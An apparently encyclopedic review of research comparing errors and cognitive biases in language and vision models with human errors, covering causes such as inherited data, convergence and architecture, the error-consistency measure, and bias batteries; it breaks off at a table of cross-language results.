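# Which AI failures are inherited human errors and which come from how models are built

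## What can cause a model's mistake, and when is it inherited from people?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They make some mistakes that people also make, and others that almost no person would make. Psychologists and computer scientists give people and models the same tricky tasks to find out where each mistake comes from, partly because a fault copied from human writing needs a different fix from one caused by how the model is built.

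People are more likely to judge an argument valid when they find its conclusion believable, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept this argument: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. It is invalid, because the essay-writers might all be people who are not students. Far fewer people accept the argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", so that it concludes that some students are professors, although its form is the same. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave newly written arguments of this type to people and to models of the time, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and found the bias in both. The bias has since weakened in the best models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural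 Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) found it in 12 of 14 models, but in the best ones it reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the departure to Monday, which removes the trick because Monday is three days after Friday. Nine models were right on only about half of the thirty riddles altered in this way, mostly because they still gave trick answers, while people were right on four in five.

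### How a model takes in text and pictures

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. It replaces each token with a number, so the model does not receive letters. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) show in *Understanding Large Language Models* that one common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and refines these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's list with information from other tokens, so the list for "bat" loses its associations with the animal if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network gives a probability for every token on the tokeniser's list. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

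In text-generating models, a causal mask restricts attention so that each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. Without the mask, a network learning to predict the next token could copy it from the input. The mask also means that the model processes the start of a prompt without any information from the end.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, across a very large corpus. This objective rewards predicting a likely falsehood as much as a likely truth. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions with good responses and on people's ratings of which outputs they prefer. They also train many recent models to write out intermediate steps before answering. A prompt that asks for step-by-step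 reasoning can have a similar effect in models without that training.

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which divides an image into patches of fixed size, treats each patch as a token and processes the patches alongside the words. Much of the older research on machine vision used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels and do not process text.

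### Five possible causes

An *inherited human error* is a mistake that a model makes because its training text contains people making or describing that mistake. For example, many web pages repeat the popular misconception that people use only a tenth of their brains, and a model that learns to continue such pages learns to repeat it too. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) identifies pretraining data as one source of models' cognitive biases, because human language contains traces of human errors.

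The model's mistake about the cowboy's horse looks like a *training-data artefact*, a failure learned from patterns in the data without copying a human mistake. Web pages that explain the original riddle are correct, but the model gives the memorised answer even though the riddle has changed. Fascendini and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail on an altered riddle when they had memorised the original better.

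People and models can also make the same mistake independently, because they face a similar task or limit. This is a *convergent error*, and optical illusions are the best example. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) showed that networks trained for basic visual tasks on natural images get brightness and colour wrong in illusions much as people do, although the details of their responses can differ. Their explanation is that a system that keeps its errors low on ordinary scenes will get some unusual ones wrong. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists related cases, including networks trained to rebuild images from edges, which reproduce illusions where people see a surface filled in.

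Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, found a similar effect in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step. They ran it backwards on a picture of two identical grey squares, one on white and one on black. Part of the way through, the square on white had become darker than the other, just as it looks to people. The 2019 networks are clearer evidence of convergence, because Stable Diffusion learned from captioned web pictures, some of which may well show illusions.

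A *structural failure* comes from the tokeniser, the network design or the training objective, and would remain even if the training text contained no human errors. One source is the causal mask, which lets later tokens draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. The network therefore processes the first and last options in a list differently, and swapping them can change its answer. Song and colleagues attribute part of this order bias to the mask, independently of the data.

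*Post-training* can also strengthen a bias or reverse it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared models before and after instruction training. Their bias score is the normalised difference between a model's answers to a misleading prompt and to a version without the misleading element. It runs from -1 to 1, and zero means no systematic bias. On a belief-bias test with valid arguments, T5 went from -0.03 to 0.50. OLMo went from 0.04 to -0.32 on the same test, but from 0.00 to 0.53 on invalid arguments. The direction of the change evidently varies between models, and even between forms of one bias.

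These causes combine. The other four terms describe sources of error, while post-training is a stage at which human errors can also enter. Song and colleagues point out that biased raters teach models to match their biases. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between models, scored the resulting models on 32 biases, and found that a model's overall bias profile followed its pretraining more closely than its instruction data. T5's jump to 0.50 may therefore reflect a tendency that came from pretraining and that later training brought out.

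An *architecture-specific failure* is a structural failure that disappears when the network design changes and the data stay the same. This category is much narrower than "not human". People would rarely answer "the horse" when the cowboy leaves on Monday, but there is no reason to expect a different network trained on the same web pages to avoid that mistake. A fault that comes from the tokeniser or the training objective could also remain after a change of network.

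### Why a likeness or a difference settles little

Resemblance alone may not show whether models inherited belief bias from people, because Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations that could produce identical wrong answers. Models may copy the bad inferences in text that people wrote, which would make the bias an inherited error. Or they may learn to rely on believability because it is useful, which would make the bias a convergent error. Most situations that people reason about are familiar and believable, so relying on believability usually helps them reach a true conclusion. Most text is believable too, so the same shortcut helps a model predict it. The test items were newly written, so the models can't have been recalling published ones, but they could still have applied a habit of reasoning absorbed from human writing.

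Looking inside a model does not settle whether its mistake was inherited from people either. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found that the internal pattern for "valid" closely resembles the one for "plausible" in models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Adding the plausibility pattern to a model's activity could flip its output on whether an argument was valid. This is strong evidence about how the error happens in a trained model, but the overlap could have come from people's bad arguments or from the fact that good arguments tend to have true conclusions. Separating those possibilities requires experiments that change the training.

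A mistake that resembles a human one can also come from the model's structure. People often give too much weight to whatever they see first, and a model may do the same because of its causal mask rather than because it learned the bias from people.

Strange errors don't reliably indicate their cause either. A convolutional network shown a cat with the texture of elephant skin will often answer "elephant", where people see a cat. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) notes that some researchers took this for a crucial difference between artificial and biological vision. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures in which only shape indicated the category, and the networks began to answer "cat". They had been able to use shape all along, but their earlier training pictures had never required it.

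### Competence and performance

Cases like that one are the basis of Firestone's wider argument, which borrows a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Competence* is the knowledge or capacity behind a system's behaviour, and *performance* is what a test elicits. Babies' clumsy hands hide what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in competence. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case the vocal tract was the only obstacle to speech, but Nim never mastered the grammar.

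Firestone asks for the same care with machines, and draws three rules for it from experiments on vision:

- Put human limits on the machine. Pixel changes too small for people to see can turn a network's "cat" into "dog", but the network reads the digital file directly, while people depend on a screen and their eyes. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the retina in front of the networks. The changes needed to fool them then gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw it briefly took it for a dog too.
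- Put the machine's limits on people. Some networks confidently label a patch of visual noise "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list, however, and when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each system. People recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop reaches a critical size, when accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually. Once Funke and colleagues selected the crops to suit the networks, they collapsed just as sharply.

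Some differences remain after these checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Limits of human eyesight can't explain the gap, because people did better, and neither can the answer options, because people and networks chose between the same two labels. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. This result makes a structural cause plausible, but to call it architecture-specific, one would still want to see another design succeed on the same data.

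Test conditions affect how both opening mistakes should be read. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on valid arguments with false conclusions, such as "some dogs are cats". It judged 61% of them correctly when it answered at once and 93% when it reasoned step by step first, so the immediate answers clearly understate what the model can do. The riddle comparison has a similar weakness, because Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models with extended reasoning switched off, while their human participants had paper and no time limit. Correct answers can also mislead. A model that remembers the horse solves the original riddle without working anything out, which Firestone calls "performance without competence".

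The distinction is also easy to abuse, since anyone can dismiss an unwelcome error as merely a performance error. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue against dismissing people's errors this way. They asked 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday events. One question asked whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. Both people and models tended to miss that it gets colder. People averaged 71% across all the questions. When people in another group were given the questions they had missed a second time later in the session, they tended to miss them again, and some defended their answers in writing, which a lapse of attention doesn't easily explain. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and their answers matched the human pattern less closely than those of weaker models did.

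## When a person and a model are both wrong, are they wrong in the same way?

Two students who each get 80 of 100 exam questions right may have missed the same 20 questions or 20 entirely different ones. The same is true of a person and a model with equal scores, so researchers compare their answers item by item to see whether they fail in the same way.

### Error consistency

The standard measure is *error consistency*: how far two systems are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for checking how well two raters agree. Two systems agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Some agreement will happen by chance. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and the mistakes are unrelated, then

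expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 1 when the systems miss exactly the same items, 0 when their mistakes overlap as often as they would by chance, and negative when they overlap less often than that.

Suppose a person and a model each score 80% and are both right or both wrong on 76% of items. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree in this way on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of items, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. On a test of 100 items, each misses 20, and they miss eight of the same items, compared with four expected by chance.

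*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proved that when accuracies are equal, kappa can be read as a rate of copying. A model that copied the person's result on a quarter of the items, and was independently right on 80% of the rest, would have a kappa of 0.25. The same kappa can also arise without copying. If both always get the easy half of the items right, and each is independently right 60% of the time on the other half, they again score 80%, agree on 76% and have a kappa of 0.25. A positive kappa may therefore mean only that the same items are hard for both, so it can't be used to distinguish an inherited human error from a convergent one.

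Unequal accuracy causes a different problem by limiting how high kappa can go. If a person scores 60% and a model 95%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the person also missed every item that the model missed. If the model is perfect, kappa is zero. A model can therefore look less human just because it makes fewer mistakes. This problem matters more as models approach perfect scores. Klein and colleagues recommend tests on which accuracy is around 75%. Because kappa is also very noisy, they recommend at least 1,000 trials for each system.

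Both problems affect the early results. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, had a kappa of only 0.07 with people, who averaged 0.33 with each other. Its kappa with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, was 0.71. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the gap between people and networks in such work to their different accuracies. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later set of 52 models, people still agreed with each other more than with the models. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because no model was clearly separated from its neighbours.

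### Same item, same answer, same conditions

A person and a model can get the same item wrong but give different wrong answers. For example, when shown a blurred photograph of a cat, the person might answer "dog" and the model "clock". Giving the same wrong answer is a further similarity, and it is stronger evidence when there are many labels to choose from. In a yes-or-no test, it adds no evidence beyond the shared mistake, because two wrong answers must be the same.

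A person and a model may both mistake the animal in a picture for a dog, but for different reasons. A sharper outline might help the person, while the model might need to see the texture of the fur. To tell whether the reasons differ, researchers have to change the conditions and see whether both systems' mistakes change in the same way. The simplest tool is a *control item*, a version of a test item with the misleading element removed. If people get the control item right and the model still gets it wrong, the misleading element can't fully explain the model's mistake. Researchers can run the same check on optical illusions by removing the surroundings that mislead the eye.

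### Distorted and contested pictures

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) studied all three levels using distorted photographs of objects from 16 categories. They compared previously collected answers from people with those of 31 models: convolutional networks, vision transformers (which use patches and attention) and vision-language models. Amounts of blur, noise and lost contrast can't be compared directly, so they graded each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy.

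Vision-language models matched people's errors most consistently. Convolutional networks matched them better than vision transformers did under mild distortion but worse under severe distortion, and their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur or noise. When contrast was severely reduced, people and models tended to fail on the same pictures but give different wrong labels.

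No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. It is too early to attribute the differences between the model families to architecture, because the vision-language models learned from captioned pictures and most of the others from a standard set of labelled photographs. Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern comes from training.

Ordinary photographs can also hide disagreements, because shape, texture and background usually point to the same answer. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created pictures to expose these disagreements. They used four classifiers trained to resist the tiny pixel changes that fool most networks. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier favoured, say, "lion" and the other "race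 car". Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for some of the 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

The classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other nine people matched each person's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Every choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers being compared, so the four classifiers' rates had to average about 50% whatever people chose. But a classifier that categorised the pictures as people do would have matched people's choices in most of its comparisons, and in a simulation such a classifier reached 86% to 88%. None of the four did noticeably better than the others, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

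These pictures were also a worst case, because the search had tailored them to these particular classifiers, and nobody can tailor a picture to one person's visual system in the same way. A fairer comparison uses 17 other classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. On average, these agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers agreed among themselves only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't share a machine-specific way of classifying these pictures either. Because the pictures have no correct answer, the study measures where people and models draw the line between categories, rather than errors in the strict sense.

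### Puzzles and lists of digits

In reasoning, people and models can make similar kinds of mistakes on different items. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. People's most common wrong answer was to turn the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

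The researchers tried to express such mistakes as explicit rules by having a language model edit a correct program for the puzzle until the program produced the wrong answer. This worked for about half of people's errors and slightly more than half of those from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B (run at three levels of effort). The faulty rules of people and models had much in common. They were often simpler than the right rule or fitted only some of the examples, and the most common fault in both groups was relying on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape.

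The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations that each faulty program had added or dropped. They tested the classifiers on 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models had sometimes got wrong. They compared errors only within the same puzzle, so that the classifiers couldn't succeed just by recognizing which puzzles people or models tended to fail. Given one human and one machine error, the classifiers correctly identified the machine's about two times in three (AUC 0.65 to 0.69), compared with half the time for guessing.

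The classifiers' AUC was 0.68 to 0.77 for model versions less accurate than people, and 0.57 to 0.63 for those more accurate than people, which is not reliably above chance. The lower AUC could mean that more accurate models make more humanlike mistakes, or it could be because they made fewer mistakes for the classifiers to learn from. The classifiers' only input was counts of operations, taken from the errors that the method could express.

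People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. Across all 400 puzzles, people's success rates had a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.34 with those of each model version, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model versions.

LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both settle for a rule that is good enough because searching further takes effort. GPT-OSS-120B's faulty rules became simpler when it ran with less reasoning effort, which supports this explanation. If so, the shared faults are convergent errors rather than inherited ones, but the researchers did not vary the models' training and so cannot rule out inheritance.

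Lowering a model's scores to human level doesn't make its mistakes human either. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.9 digits on average, while every model managed twenty. The researchers tried two main ways to make the models forget. They prompted the models with a reminder that people have limited memory and make mistakes, or they used a "compactor", which let a model store only four short notes and made it answer from those alone. The compactor brought scores on the digit test much closer to people's, and the prompt did so for a few models.

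The mistakes still differed. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time, compared with 56.1% for models with the memory prompt and 94.1% for models with the compactor. Models given the prompt often repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, and 87% of their wrong answers had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. The compactor often cut the list short, which may explain its long runs of errors. The limit of four notes came from a well-known estimate of human working memory, so giving a model a human limit does not necessarily reproduce human errors.

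### Conditions for a fair comparison

Some of these differences could come from how people and models were tested, so both should get the same instructions. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of when to follow or break workplace rules, people read the same text as the models, and the only difference was that people answered by pressing buttons. Researchers who don't give people the same instructions have to guess how people would respond. Some saw models do well even with misleading instructions and concluded that models don't use instructions as people do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) describes an experiment that gave such instructions to people too, and warns that researchers' intuitions about human behaviour are often wrong. The ARC comparison doesn't quite match conditions, since people coloured cells on a screen while the models wrote rows of digits.

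The items should also be new, so that models can't reproduce memorized answers. The ARC puzzles have been public for years, whereas Reznik and colleagues generated new pictures.

Careless participants can make human errors look random, so studies include attention checks, questions that anyone paying attention will get right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) excluded four of its 424 participants for failing these checks. Online participants may also use a chatbot to answer, which would make people look more like models than they are. Studdiford and Lupyan considered whether this had inflated the item-by-item match between people and models in their test of everyday reasoning.

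A single answer from a model can be a fluke, because the program running it usually picks each token partly at random. LeGris and colleagues took ten answers to each puzzle from every model version. Repetition helps with people too. Reznik and colleagues showed each participant 30 of the pictures twice to check whether their choices were consistent.

Finally, a model's agreement with people should be judged against how much people agree with each other, since even they don't agree perfectly. The 17 extra classifiers fell 33 percentage points short of 100%, but 14 points short of the agreement between two people. Xu and colleagues likewise divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another on the same kind of distortion. They left out the most extreme distortions, where people were only guessing and their mistakes had almost no pattern for a model to match.

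## Do models show the judgement and reasoning biases that people show?

Models share some of people's well-known biases, lack others and show a few more strongly than people do. The pattern shifts from one generation to the next, and most of the results below come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so they may not hold for the newest ones.

### How a bias battery works

A bias battery is a large set of short decision problems, each with a treatment version meant to trigger a bias and a control version. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built a battery for 30 biases. One of these is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In their example, the model chooses how much of a budget a marketing manager should spend on promoting a new phone service, from 0% to 100% in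 steps of ten. The treatment version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

The two answers together give a bias score. Malberg and colleagues measure how far each answer lies from a reference value. If the anchor is the reference value, the score is

bias score = (control distance − treatment distance) / the larger of the two distances

Suppose a model picks 50% in the control version and 80% in the treatment version. These answers lie 37 and 7 points from the anchor, so the score is (37 − 7) / 37 = 0.81. If the model had instead picked 20% after seeing the anchor, the score would be (37 − 67) / 67 = −0.45, because the answer moved away from the anchor. Two identical answers score zero. Because the score is relative, it can exaggerate small shifts. Moving from 80% to 90% is a single step on the scale but scores (7 − 3) / 7 = 0.57.

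Malberg and colleagues used GPT-4o to fit their templates to 200 management scenarios, producing 30,000 tests. They found flaws in three of the 300 tests they checked by hand. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models they tested. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models and found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. These results show that models have biases, but comparing models with people also requires human answers, from either a new sample or earlier research.

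### Early models and classic puzzles

The first comparisons relied heavily on famous puzzles. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) gave seven models 12 tasks, ten times each, and compared their answers with earlier findings about people. GPT-4 gave a correct answer with sound reasoning 69% of the time, while the smallest Llama 2 model was wrong 78% of the time. Most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Many were illogical, and in some the reasoning was correct but the final answer didn't match it.

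Another team wrote new versions of such puzzles and gave them to people and to successive OpenAI models. In one of the original puzzles, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports that the oldest models gave no sensible answers, the intermediate ones often made the same intuitive mistake as people, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. The questions that people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models.

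In the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a D always has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3, and Wason attributed this to confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports a rule. People do better when the rule describes a realistic situation, and Lampinen and colleagues, who also tested belief bias, found that models do too.

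More recent models have almost solved the realistic version. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, replaced the cards with airline passengers and the rule with a passport requirement. They tested 169 people in English, Hebrew or Russian, and three models in August 2025. In English, 19% of people answered correctly, while GPT-4o was correct 84% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash every time.

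### Human-like preferences, more rational beliefs

Economists distinguish people's preferences, such as how much risk they will accept, from their beliefs about what is likely. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that models resemble people more in their preferences than in their beliefs. They asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 six preference questions and ten belief questions, 100 times each. The questions came from classic research published long before the models were trained. The researchers counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational and matched the most common answer in the original research; they did not collect new answers from people.

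Suppose people are asked to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choose between a certain extra $500 and an even chance of an extra $1,000 or nothing. Most take the certain $500. When they instead imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, most gamble. Yet both questions offer the same choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. People choose differently because one question describes gains and the other losses.

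Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three. Of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. As models improved, their answers became more human-like on preference questions but more rational on belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, while its successor, Claude 3 Opus, did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions rationally, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten that way.

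Bini and colleagues also gave six of the models two tasks that were closer to real financial decisions than the classic questions. In one, models saw a chart of a randomly generated series and forecast its next values. People tend to expect such a series to stay close to its recent values for longer than it does. Smaller models made this mistake too, while larger ones mostly avoided it when forecasting one step ahead but made it when forecasting five steps ahead. In the other task, models saw 1,000 share-price charts and decided how much to invest. Visually striking price movements influence people, and they influenced larger models more than smaller ones. So the split between preferences and beliefs does not come only from memorised questions, but it has exceptions, such as the larger models' five-step forecasts.

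When more capable models make mistakes in logic, those mistakes can also be more likely to resemble human ones. The erotetic theory of reasoning holds that people treat what they are told as raising questions, and go wrong when they settle on an answer too early. Researchers used the theory to generate 383 new problems, each with a predicted human fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. More capable models were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the predicted fallacies, with a modest correlation of 0.36. Reversing the order of the premises made the fallacies less common in many models, as it does in people.

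### Biases that are weaker in models

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In the best-known example, people read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests she is a feminist. They then rate "feminist and bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

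*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) tested for this mistake in less familiar questions. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 553 Americans had estimated the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning various states and combinations of states. In November 2025 the researchers asked GPT-5 the same questions once for each participant, telling it to answer as someone of that participant's age, gender, education and home state. People committed the fallacy in 58.5% of their judgements about combinations, and GPT-5 in 18.8%. In more than a third of their fallacies, people rated the combination as more likely than *either* of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

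Part of the gap may reflect how noisy people's estimates are. Some theories hold that people have coherent beliefs but report them imprecisely, and random error alone will sometimes make them rate "A and B" as more likely than A. People's estimates of Biden's and Trump's chances of winning the same state missed a total of 100% by 25 points on average, while GPT-5's almost always added up exactly. GPT-5's rate of conjunction fallacies was also strongly correlated (0.97) with its rate of the opposite mistake, rating "A or B" as less likely than A, but in people the two rates were unrelated. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that one process produces both mistakes in GPT-5.

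GPT-5's training data would have included the election result, but recall doesn't explain its answers well. For example, it rated Trump more likely than Biden to win Georgia, which Biden won.

Most models also avoid two common human mistakes about causes. Suppose a car won't start, and either a flat battery or an empty tank could be responsible. Finding that the tank is empty should make a flat battery seem less likely, because the empty tank already accounts for the problem. This inference is called *explaining away*, and people do too little of it. If nobody has tried to start the car and the two faults are independent, an empty tank is not evidence about the battery. People often treat one fault as evidence for the other anyway, which is called a *Markov violation*.

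*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 48 students from a study published in 2017. The researchers measured explaining away as the drop in the estimated probability of one cause when the other turns out to be present. The students' estimates dropped by about 10 percentage points, and most models' dropped by much more. Most models also showed almost no Markov violations, though a few made this human mistake. When the researchers replaced the names of the causes and effects with random strings of characters, most models still avoided both weak explaining away and Markov violations, so they were not just drawing on what they had learned about the original topics.

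The students' answers are not necessarily worse than the models'. The students seem to have allowed for causes that the story didn't mention, which is often sensible outside a laboratory, whereas most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* also points out that people's shortcuts often work.

### Biases that are stronger in models

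People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no", a tendency people did not share, so rewording a question could change their decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

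That second tendency complicates the measurement of omission bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 new pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The question in the first version is whether to have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so a concern for the outcome cannot explain both answers. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias.

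The rate of omission bias fell with model size in all three families Lee and colleagues compared: from 55% to 30% in Gemma 3, from 49% to 11% in Llama 3.1 and from 27% to 17% in Qwen3.5. But a model that tends to say "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction, because "no" means inaction in both versions. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. These produced omission bias about 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% for scenarios drawn at random from the full set. They tested no people, so we can't tell from their rates whether the bias is stronger in models.

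In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral tests were highly sensitive to trivial changes of format, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Models also judge character from faces. People readily decide that one stranger looks more competent than another, although such impressions have little or no basis in fact. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed models pairs of computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had designed to look more or less competent. GPT-4o picked the face designed to look more competent in 88% of 600 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89%, GPT-5 in 94% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 96%. The estimated figure for people was 63%.

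The human figure is less reliable than the others because Lehr and colleagues calculated it from people's ratings of single faces on a nine-point scale, rather than from people making the same choices. They also had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on that scale, and its ratings again followed the designed features much more closely than people's did. The faces came from published research, but GPT-4o could not identify them or their source. Its judgements of monkey pictures also matched people's impressions in 66% of trials, which makes it less likely that it was recalling labels attached to particular pictures.

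In medicine, the result depended on both the bias and the model. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) wrote ten short patient cases, each testing a different bias, in two versions. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer as 500 imaginary clinicians. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended lung-cancer surgery 75% of the time when the case gave survival rates, but 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among doctors in earlier research on a similar case, which could have been in the training data.

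GPT-4 was biased in nine of the ten cases. The exception was base-rate neglect, the common mistake of ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a test result. GPT-4 calculated the probability of disease correctly more than 90% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare. Doctors often struggle with this calculation. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its other biases were the opposite of people's.

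### Does a bias follow the language of the prompt?

If models inherited a bias from the text of each language, one might expect them to do worst in the languages whose speakers do worst. Grander and colleagues gave people and models the same three problems in English, Hebrew and Russian, which allows a rough test of this. One was the passport problem. The others asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, and whether the letter R (or its equivalent) more often comes first or third in a word. People tend to answer such questions by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Words beginning with R are easier to think of, but R is more common in third place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

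| | "Yes" or "no" (English / Hebrew / Russian) | Position of R (English / Hebrew / Russian) | Passport problem (English / Hebrew / Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 / 67 / 19 | 24 / 24 / 36 | 19 / 29 / 49 |
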